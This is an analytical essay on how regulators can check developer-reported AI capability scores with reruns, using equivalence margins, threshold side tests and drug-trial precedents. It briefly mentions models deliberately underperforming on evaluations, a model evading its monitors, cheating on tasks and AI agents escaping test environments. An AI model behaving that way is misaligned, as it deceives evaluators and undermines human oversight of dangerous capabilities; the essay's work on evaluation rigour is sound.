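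The lost and gained columns also help explain a gap. Random variation between two identical set-ups produces roughly equal numbers of losses and gains. Under the strict rule, all 91 changes were in the same direction, which points to a fault in the marking. A regulator who sees such a pattern should check the marking before rerunning the model.

Singh's study of set-ups tested one small model on few items, so its exact figures will not apply to other evaluations. But the same mistake could happen with any model whose answers a program has to extract from free text.

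### Why compression is only a rough guide to reruns

Singh's discordance rates could be too high or too low for planning a regulator's rerun, even though they come from many comparisons.

Singh's discordance rates could be too high for a rerun because compression changes the model, while a rerun is supposed to test the same model on both sides. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without asking it to write anything. On such a test, an unchanged model with identical calculations would give the same answers every time, so the discordance rate would be zero, compared with Singh's median of 14% for MMLU.

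The rates could be too low for models that write long answers or use tools, because random sampling adds variation unrelated to compression. The software-repair agent discussed earlier had a discordance rate of about 22% between runs of the same model in the same set-up.

Repeating runs also helps less with differences caused by compression than with those caused by random sampling. Compression tends to change the results on the same items in every run, so only testing more items can show whether the losses and gains balance out over a wider range of questions.

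A regulator with no better information could start by assuming 12%. A 5-point margin would then require about 410 items, with one run per side.

### The gap around dangerous capabilities

This evidence comes almost entirely from general benchmarks that anyone can download. Batzner and colleagues reran models with about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the ones regulators worry about. Singh's audit covers only 16 claims, all about compression, and that is too few to estimate how common good practice is across the field.

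Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of results in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks with tools. Their safety category is meant for tests of whether a model avoids harm, detects toxic text or resists attempts to misuse it, though it also includes some cybersecurity tests. But a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is usually agentic, and independent results are scarcer for agentic benchmarks.

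Developers also have good reasons to keep some dangerous-capability tests private. Publishing the questions could help people who want to cause harm, and the answers could leak into the training data of later models. Outsiders cannot rerun a test they cannot see, so we can learn little from a public database about how often such reruns would agree. A regulator with access to a private test will have to measure its discordance rate directly, by running the developer's set-up at least twice before comparing any scores.

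## Setting the margin by distance to a threshold and by the cost of error

In the running example, the developer reports 62%, the regulator gets 60% on the same 400 items, and the discordance rate is 10%. If there is a capability threshold at 65%, the reported score is 3 points below it. A declared margin of 5 points then allows a match even if the model's true score in the regulator's set-up is 66%, which is over the threshold.

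Collecting more data does not solve this. If the developer's true score is 62% and the regulator's is 66%, a rerun with 400 items has about a 16% chance of showing that the scores differ by less than 5 points, and a rerun with 4,000 items has about a 64% chance. But the regulator needs to know whether the model is over the threshold, and a small difference between the scores does not establish that.

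Because direction now matters, we reverse the subtraction and take the regulator's score minus the developer's. A positive difference then means that the regulator found more capability than the developer reported.

### Four rules near a threshold

A regulator could keep the 5-point margin for every evaluation, or cap it at the distance to the threshold, which is 3 points here. It could also set a separate limit in each direction, such as −5 and +3, or drop the match test near a threshold and test only which side the score is on. In that last case, the evaluator checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the regulator's own score lies wholly below or wholly above 65%. One run of the 400 items has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the interval extends 1.8 points on either side of the score.

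The table shows the verdicts for four possible reruns, each with 40 discordant items.

| Rule | Regulator gets 54% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of ±5 | mismatch | match | match | undecided |
| Margin capped at ±3 | mismatch | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Limits of −5 and +3 | mismatch | match | undecided | undecided |
| Side test only | below | below | undecided | above |

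The fixed margin is too wide at a score of 64%. The interval for the difference, −0.6 to +4.6 points, is inside the margin, but an increase of 4.6 points would put the model over the threshold.

The capped margin prevents that match, but it also rejects the rerun at 60%, where the interval runs from −4.6 to +0.6. If the model is a few points less capable than reported, the developer's conclusion that it is below the threshold still holds. With limits of −5 and +3, the rerun at 60% passes and the one at 64% does not. With 400 items, identical set-ups also have a little over a 50% chance of matching under these separate limits, compared with 20% under the capped margin.

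However, the +3 limit depends on the developer's 62%, which is one noisy result. If the developer's true score is 63.5%, a limit of +3 allows the regulator's true score to be as high as 66.5%. The side test avoids this because the threshold is a fixed number. It is also the only rule that gives a clear answer at 67%. But it treats 54% as favourably as 60%, although an 8-point fall from 62% suggests something is wrong with one of the set-ups.

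It seems best to declare two tests together. A match test with a 5-point margin checks the reported score, and a side test checks the developer's conclusion. A rerun at 60% passes both. At 64% the scores match but the conclusion is undecided, and at 67% the conclusion is wrong whatever the result of the match test. Requiring a rerun to pass both tests does not raise the risk of a false pass, for the same reason that TOST can use two 5% tests.

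### When a lower score is a warning

A low score on a rerun is reassuring only if the regulator drew out the model's abilities as well as the developer did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluation results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise calls for conservative evaluations, because other people may try much harder to elicit a capability than the company did when testing for it.

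The way refusals are scored can change a result enough to move it across a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% when refusals and evasive answers counted as failures, and 90.00% when they counted as successes. A regulator who reran the test and counted them as failures could therefore get a score about 27 points lower than the adjusted one, and below the threshold.

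SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used a third method when it tested a pre-release version of Astra, leaving out refused questions. It reported 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI reported 55.78% with refusals counted as failures and 63.11% with refusals counted as successes, which implies about 60% by SecureBio's method. All of these scores are well above OpenAI's 31% threshold for this test, so the choice of method doesn't affect whether the model crosses it.

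A model might also underperform on evaluations deliberately. Astra could do this without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

The match test should keep its lower limit. If the regulator's score is well below the developer's, someone should check the prompts, tools and refusals before accepting it as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Otherwise a model could be cleared because an outside tester got only 60%, even though its developer reported 67%.

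### What it costs to be close

The table shows how much testing each approach needs for an 80% chance of success at 10% discordance, assuming the set-ups are identical and the true score equals the reported one. The match test's margin equals the distance from the threshold.

| Distance to threshold | Items for a match test, 1 run per side | Items for a side test, 1 run by the regulator | Runs of a 400-item test: match | Runs of a 400-item test: side |
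|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 343 | 124 | 1 per side | 1 |
| 3 points | 952 | 344 | 3 per side | 1 |
| 2 points | 2,141 | 773 | 6 per side | 2 |
| 1 point | 8,564 | 3,092 | 22 per side | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 34,255 | 12,365 | 86 per side | 31 |

The side test needs only about 36% as many items because it has the noise of one run instead of two and only one edge to rule out. But with long agent tasks, no practical rerun could establish a match within 1 point, and even the side test would be expensive.

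If the threshold concerns accuracy on similar items in general, and not just these 400, the larger textbook standard error applies. One run at 62% then gives an interval that extends up to 66%, so the developer's own result would not establish that the model is below 65%.

The table below shows the same calculations for OpenAI's four tests for its "High" level of biological capability. The scores count refusals as successes, and the last two columns assume one run per side and 10% discordance.

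| Test | Items | Astra's score | Threshold | Distance | Smallest margin for a match test | Smallest distance for a side test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 63.1% | 31% | 32.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 108 | 45.4% | 54% | 8.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 90.0% | 80% | 10.0 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 156 | 63.5% | 36.4% | 27.1 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

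A regulator could probably confirm which side of the threshold Astra is on in all four tests with one run of each. For ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, though, one run from each party would be slightly too noisy to show that their results match within a margin equal to Astra's distance from the threshold.

### Treating an unresolved model as over the threshold

When a side test is undecided, the cautious choice is to treat the model as over the threshold. Developers already do this voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI applied its High biology safeguards to a version of GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

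In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of hacking capability. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The precautions were justified this time, but we can't tell from one case how often such precautions are unnecessary.

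OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

Noise adds to this burden by lowering the effective threshold. With one run of 400 items, a model with a true score of 63% has a 56% chance of passing a side test at 65%. A model at 64% has a 23% chance with one run and an 81% chance with eight. Developers of safe models near the threshold therefore have a reason to supply more runs.

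A regulator should also check whether the threshold already includes a buffer. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. If 65% were an alert threshold set well below the level of real danger, treating every undecided model as over it would add a second buffer. The regulator may want both, but it should choose the total amount of caution deliberately.

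### A narrower margin or a lower error rate

When an error would have serious consequences, a regulator can narrow the margin to tolerate only smaller differences, or lower the permitted false-match rate to require more certainty that the true difference is within the margin.

| Margin | Permitted false-match rate | Items for an 80% chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% | 343 |
| 5 points | 1% | 521 |
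| 5 points | 0.1% | 765 |
| 2.5 points | 5% | 1,371 |

Cutting the risk of a false match by a factor of 50 takes a little over twice as many items, while halving the margin takes four times as many.

But lowering the false-match rate does not protect against differences inside the margin. With 10,000 items and a false-match rate of 1%, a true difference of 4 points still passes a 5-point test about 80% of the time. If 4 points would matter, the margin has to be narrower. Drug regulators tightened the limits for medicines with a narrow therapeutic index and kept the false-match rate at 5%.

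The two tests can have different error rates. A regulator might accept a 5% risk of error in the match test but only 1% in the side test, where a mistake could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. The rerun at 60% would still pass both, since the upper end of its side-test interval would rise only from 61.8% to 62.6% at the 1% rate.

### An example with costs

One way to choose the error rate for the side test is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that treating a dangerous model as safe would cost society $190 million on average, and that putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe model would cost $10 million. Both figures are invented. If p is the probability that the model's true score is 65% or higher, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

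accept the model as below the threshold: 190 × p

require safeguards: 10 × (1 − p)

Requiring safeguards has the lower expected loss once p exceeds 10/200, or 5%. A 5% error rate therefore makes sense if a false reassurance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the rate should be 1%.

The next table assumes that the regulator has run the 400 items once and had no view about the score beforehand.

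| Regulator's score | Probability of being over the threshold | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | under 0.01% | under $0.01 million | $10.0 million |
| 63% | 3.7% | $7.0 million | $9.6 million |
| 64% | 18.6% | $35.3 million | $8.1 million |

Requiring safeguards becomes cheaper than accepting the model when the result rises from 63% to 64%. The regulator could also postpone the decision and run the test again. After a first result of 64%, seven more runs would reduce the expected cost of a mistake from $8.1 million to about $2.4 million, so they are worth buying if they cost less than $5.7 million in total, including the cost of waiting. After a first result of 60%, more runs would be worth almost nothing.

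Nobody has reliable figures to put into this calculation. In its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve priority. A regulator can still judge how much worse a false reassurance is than a false alarm. At 64%, safeguards are the better choice for anyone who thinks a false reassurance is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree about whether it is 20 or 200 times as bad can still agree to require safeguards.

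The example also assumes that harm jumps at exactly 65%, but a model at 64.9% is hardly safer than one at 65.1%. If harm rises gradually, the upper end of the interval is more informative than the verdict, as Koobs and Koning argue about bounds in general.

### How drug trials justify a one-sided limit

Non-inferiority trials test whether a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Researchers often use them because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They generally take two steps to justify the limit on how much worse the new drug can be. First, they estimate from earlier trials how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. That difference is the widest defensible limit, because a new drug that lost all of that benefit might be useless. They then use clinical judgement to choose a narrower limit, often half as wide, so that the new drug has to keep a substantial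 part of the benefit.

In a rerun, the distance to the threshold corresponds to the whole benefit, because a rise of 3 points would overturn the developer's conclusion. A regulator who wanted to leave some room could require evidence that the true score is below 63.5%, halfway between the reported score and the threshold. For a model whose true score is 62%, that would take about 1,370 items instead of 344. The Code of Practice's call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" could justify this stricter requirement, but only if someone states the figure and the reason for it. Declaring the figure in advance would not be enough, as the makers of the anticlotting drug ximelagatran found.

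Researchers also allow for uncertainty in the first step by using the cautious end of the confidence interval from the earlier trials. AI thresholds need similar care because many are estimates too. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts. If those 12 were a random sample of experts, there would be a 7% chance that the true 80th percentile was higher than all their scores. The cautious end of the confidence interval here is the lower one, since a lower threshold triggers safeguards sooner. With 12 experts, it would be about the seventh-lowest score, close to the median.

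### Do numbers decide?

The calculations so far assume that a score determines whether a model needs safeguards. In their 2026 documents, the leading developers use scores to inform that decision but rarely base it on scores alone.

OpenAI comes closest to a numerical rule. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution because three of the four scores were above their thresholds. It concluded that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical because none of four other scores reached its threshold. But OpenAI calls the thresholds "indicative", and it based three of the four Critical thresholds partly on a survey of 14 experts. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

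Judgement played a larger part in the hacking assessment. OpenAI defines the Critical level in words, for example as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a newer version of the test. OpenAI's experts also watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system.

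Anthropic relies more heavily on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy contains a few numbers, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but defines the biological thresholds in words.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. The 0.81 could easily fall below 0.80 in a rerun, but that would matter little, because Anthropic was already treating models of this class as able to help people make known biological weapons.

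In tests for the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, Mythos 5.1 beat the benchmark for predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. It also scored above the 90th percentile of human participants on a task that involved predicting how RNA sequences behave. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor. Anthropic describes the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision.

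Companies can also choose different cut-offs for the same test. On SecureBio's virology test, Anthropic uses the average expert score, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the same experts. A model that scored 27% would be above Anthropic's cut-off but below OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's critical levels also describe what a model could do, and its alert thresholds may combine scores with expert opinion. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it is still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the threshold. This could be a sensible correction, but it carries the same risk as choosing a margin after seeing the result. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement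 with limited external accountability.

METR, an outside evaluator of advanced models, tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. R&D World reports an estimate of about 11 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of its figures robust, but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

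### What a score margin can add to a judgement

A regulator can still check scores that feed into a broader judgement. It can test OpenAI's reasoning that three of four scores were above their thresholds by testing which side of its threshold each score falls on. The regulator should spend most of its effort on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, where the scores are closest to their thresholds, and on how OpenAI counted refusals.

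A margin can also help compare models. Anthropic based its judgement partly on Mythos 5.1 showing only "modest capability gains" over earlier models. The company could declare in advance the largest gain, in points, that counts as modest on each test, and a regulator could then check whether the true gain was smaller.

When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not regard these as meaningful differences in dangerous capability, which is an informal claim of equivalence. That seems reasonable when both models score more than 30 percentage points above the cut-off, but the same shifts could mislead anyone using the test to judge whether a new model is a modest improvement on the last one.

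A margin is of little use when a test is too easy. If both sides get 100% on ExploitBench, their scores match, but the test can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far more capable.

Margins in percentage points do not apply to expert opinion either. When three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone build a weapon, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. A regulator that repeated this with three other experts could get a very different average even if nobody had made a mistake. The regulator would need a larger panel and a rating scale agreed with the developer beforehand to check this part of the developer's case.

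## Who declares the margin, and what happens after each verdict

A regulator that adopts a 5-point match test must also decide who sets the margin and what happens after each verdict. Both decisions affect how developers behave long before a rerun begins.

### Who should choose the figure, and when

The developer knows the evaluation best, including how much its scores vary between runs, but it gains from a wide margin. Drug trials have the same problem. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* warns that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

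A regulator has less reason to be lenient, but it isn't neutral either. If it pays for the rerun, a wide margin saves it money. It could also pick a very narrow margin for a company it already distrusts.

A standards body could set the margin before anyone knows which company it will affect. The 80–125% limits for generic drugs work this way, so no company can negotiate its own limits. But AI evaluations change faster than most committees work, and developers employ many of the people who understand these evaluations.

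The best time to declare the margin is before the developer's own final run, when nobody knows either score. If the margin first appears in the documentation published with the score, the developer has already seen its results. For example, a developer that knows its reported score is 4 points below what the model usually gets can declare a margin of 8 and expect to pass. Waiting until just before the rerun lets the regulator study the final settings, but by then both sides know the developer's score, which weakens the 5% guarantee.

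A standards body could reasonably publish default margins for broad types of evaluation. The regulator would then hear the developer's views and confirm or change the default before the developer's final run. Many scores will already exist when a regulator first looks at them. In those cases, the regulator could keep the default or ask someone who has not seen the score to choose the margin.

### What the EU procedure provides

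The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for how the Commission will use its power to evaluate general-purpose models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

It allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can use, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection, which matters for a rerun that needs many repeats. With this much access, a regulator could copy a developer's set-up almost exactly.

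The Commission can require the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the test items. It may also leave the Commission with the only record of its runs, so that record has to be complete.

Independent experts may run the tests. In assessing their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing. If the case moves towards a fine, the provider receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.

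The regulation contains no rule for comparing the Commission's results with the provider's, but its procedure could accommodate one. Before requesting access, the AI Office may discuss internal testing with the provider in a structured dialogue, as the European Commission explains on its page about Article 92. That would be a good time to collect the settings and the results of repeated runs. The Commission could then state the margin in its formal decision requesting access. If it recorded the margin only in an internal document, the provider would have no right to see it and could not check that the margin was set before the data were collected.

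No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the first step is always a request for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Those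 cases concern containment rather than the reproducibility of evaluation scores.

Later EU guidance is mostly about who should evaluate models and what access they should have. The European Commission's October report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. On 23 November, the AI Act's scientific panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so the panel could still produce a rule for comparing scores.

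### When many evaluations have to match

If every evaluation on a long list must match, most honest developers will fail. The table shows the chance that every evaluation passes when all the set-ups are identical and the results are independent. The item counts are for a 5-point margin, 10% discordance and one run per side.

| Chance that each one matches | Items needed in each | All 5 match | All 20 match |
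|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 343 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 433 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 520 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 713 | 95% | 82% |

Going from 80% to 99% takes only about twice as much data. Two runs per side of a 400-item test would be enough, and all 20 would then match about 91% of the time.

Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024), a drug company that needs every comparison to succeed doesn't have to correct the 5% significance level for multiple comparisons, but its study should be large enough to pass them all. If one success among several is enough, the company has to consider a correction. An AI developer should also have to consider one if it could advertise whichever evaluations happened to match.

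The agency also describes a company that tests two formulations for different regions. The company needs no correction, because a failure in one region does not affect patients in the other. A regulator that makes separate decisions about biology and hacking could treat those evaluations the same way.

The regulator also doesn't have to combine the 20 verdicts into one. If the set-ups are identical and each evaluation has an 80% chance of matching, about four of the 20 will be undecided, but the chance of even one mismatch is below one in 1,000. Four undecided results are therefore a reason to collect more data, while a single mismatch is a reason to investigate.

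### Testing again until something passes

If a true difference is exactly as large as the margin, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one false match. Drug companies could once benefit from this by submitting only the studies that passed. FDA (2003) reported that companies with both passing and failing studies of a final formulation had generally done so, and that the agency was usually unaware of the failing ones. FDA (2009) required companies to submit every study.

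An AI developer could do the same by running the 400-item test ten times and reporting only the lowest score, which would typically understate the model's capability by about 1.7 points. With a 5-point margin, this would often go undetected unless the developer had to disclose all its runs.

A second attempt is sometimes legitimate because the first was too small. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Investigation of Bioequivalence* (2010) allowed a company to test one group of volunteers, analyse the results, and recruit a second group if the first had not shown equivalence. The company had to plan this in advance and use a stricter test. Without that adjustment, analysing the data twice would raise the overall risk of falsely finding equivalence to about 8% if the second stage doubled the data. A common choice is a 94.12% interval at both stages instead of the usual 90%. *10th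 Anniversary of a Two-Stage Design in Bioequivalence* describes this as a punishment for choosing the two-stage design, since it allows a false-equivalence risk of only 2.94% at the first analysis.

In the running example, where the developer gets 62% and the regulator 60%, the 94.12% interval runs from −0.98 to +4.98 points, so the scores still match within 5 points, but only just. If they had not matched, the regulator could have gone on to the second stage under its own rules.

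The penalty is modest when products are similar and the data are precise. *Bioequivalence evaluation of two cariprazine hard capsule formulations* reports a planned two-stage study that stopped after the first 29 participants. Its 90% interval for peak concentration was 85.07% to 99.33%. A 94.12% interval would have had a lower bound of about 84%, which still passes.

A regulator may find after the first stage that discordance is 20% instead of the expected 10%, and need twice as many runs as planned. For such cases, Koenig, Wolfsegger and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive two-stage bioequivalence trials with early stopping and sample size re-estimation*, propose calculating a separate p-value for each stage and combining the two by a rule fixed beforehand. This controls the error risk even if the first stage's result changes the size of the second.

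Whichever method the regulator uses, it should write down the maximum number of stages. Otherwise a developer can always ask for one more.

### Small steps that add up

Each comparison in a series can stay within the margin while the total change far exceeds it. Drug-trial researchers call this biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for testing the next one. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments, the last of which is 40% less effective than the original.

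Suppose a developer updates its model five times, and each update raises the true score on a hacking test by 2 points. The developer compares each version with the one before, using a 5-point margin and four fresh runs of 400 items for each version. Each comparison has about a 98% chance of a match, and all five will match about 92% of the time. But the final version's true score is 10 points higher than the first's, so comparing those two directly would almost certainly give a mismatch.

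The EU's Code of Practice could allow this kind of drift if each model that qualifies as similarly safe can then serve as the reference for the next. A regulator's test software can also drift if technicians check each update only against the previous version.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled data, not only on its result in the latest trial. Similarly, an AI developer could keep the first fully assessed model and its item-level results, and compare every later version with them. The margin would then limit the total change from that model. To move the reference point, the developer would have to repeat the full assessment.

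### Who pays for an undecided result

A developer that expects an unfavourable rerun can make an undecided verdict likely by reporting a single run of a small test. With 100 items and 10% discordance, identical set-ups would match within 5 points at most 45% of the time, no matter how many times the regulator repeated its side of the test. Ten runs on each side would raise that to more than 99%.

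The simplest remedy is to charge whoever caused the shortage of data. Before the rerun, the regulator would state how many runs it needs from each side. If the developer provided too few, it would have to pay for more or lose the right to cite the score as confirmed. If the developer provided its share but the regulator ran too few, the regulator would pay. If the developer always had to pay, a regulator could cast doubt on a score by running a cheap test.

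Some kinds of carelessness make a match more likely because they shrink the difference between the two results. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In an AI rerun, if a broken tool made 30% of items impossible for both sides, a true difference of 6 points would shrink to about 4.2 and fall inside the margin. Checking that a much weaker model scores clearly lower would catch a complete failure, but finding a partial one may require reading the transcripts.

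### Equal totals with different answers

Two set-ups can have the same total score while getting different items right, as happened with many compressed models. Suppose a test has 400 items, 100 of them about virology. The regulator's run loses 20 correct answers on virology and gains 20 on other topics. The difference in total score is zero, with an interval of about 2.6 points either side, so the totals match. But the virology score falls by 20 points, and the 90% interval for that fall starts at 13 points.

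A regulator can see this only if both parties keep a record for each item, which should include a question ID, the model's answer, the mark and the run number. The regulator should also list in advance any groups of items that must match separately, because searching enough groups afterwards will turn up one that differs by chance.

Item-level records allow another check that needs no margin. If two of the developer's runs disagree on 10% of the 400 items, but a developer's run and a regulator's run disagree on 17%, the two set-ups probably handle some items differently, even if the total scores match.

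Codes and marks are enough for most of the comparison. If the Commission's experts need to see the questions, the EU regulation requires them to protect confidential information.

### What should follow each verdict

After a match, the regulator can accept the developer's score as reproduced for that model version and set-up. It should publish the margin, the interval and the number of runs. A match does not mean the model is safe or the evaluation was good, and the test against the capability threshold stays separate.

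A mismatch should start an investigation, but it does not prove that the developer misreported anything. Old software, a different copy of the model or a strict answer-marking program can cause very large gaps, and the regulator may also have made the mistake. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 reruns include 20 with misreported scores and 100 with innocent set-up errors, and that these 120 are the only mismatches. Only one mismatch in six would then involve misreporting. Innocent errors were easy to find in the published reruns.

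The investigation can begin with the easiest checks: the two sides confirm that they used the same items and the same model version, then score each other's saved answers. If the gap remains, the regulator runs the developer's complete software package. If this reproduces the developer's score, the cause is probably a difference between the set-ups. If it does not, the investigators next check the model version, the way the developer served it, and the reported number.

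Meanwhile, the higher score is usually the safer estimate of a dangerous capability, unless the model was able to look up the answers in the run that produced it.

A mismatch alone is not enough evidence for a penalty. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, or for giving misleading information. A declared margin would still help at that stage, because the provider has 21 days to answer and could dispute specific figures rather than someone's impression that the scores were too far apart.

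If the result is undecided, the planned second stage should follow by a set deadline, because the model may already be on sale. If the verdict is still undecided when the data run out, the regulator should report that and give the smallest margin the data support. Neither the developer nor the regulator could then cite the rerun as confirmation or as evidence of a fault. If the model is near a capability threshold, extra safeguards may be sensible while the verdict is undecided.

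### The case for expert judgement

The main alternative is to let experts look at each case as a whole, which is close to what the EU does now. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if discussions are not enough. The AI Office is also exploring embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on it for January 2027. The listed topics include evaluators' qualifications, access and right to publish, but not how to compare scores.

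Supporters of expert judgement can point out that experts can question whether a score deserves any trust, as with the official HELM score based on blank answers, while a margin only tests how closely the score was reproduced. The worst incidents of 2026 were not disagreements about scores. Virkkunen told ECO that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and reproducing every benchmark score exactly would not have revealed that.

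They can also argue that the margin is a guess, so a formal verdict may give an arbitrary figure more authority than it deserves. Developers would also learn to tailor their work to satisfy the rule. For long agent tasks, a small regulator might learn more from a week of reading transcripts than from paying for 20 more runs.

These are strong arguments, especially for studies with human participants, very small tests and new kinds of risk. But experts who have seen both scores can decide that 5 points is close for one company and suspicious for another, and it would be hard to show that they had been inconsistent. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also grow sympathetic to it. The Commission's workshop may discuss cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators, which could reduce that risk.

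Drug regulators use both methods. A bioequivalence study has to meet limits set in advance, but if several studies of the same product under the same conditions disagree, the European Medicines Agency considers all the evidence together and asks the company to justify its claim. It does not let a company pool studies to get a pass if none of them passed individually. An AI regulator could give its experts similar freedom to explain a verdict, or to depart from it with written reasons, as long as the original verdict stayed on the record.
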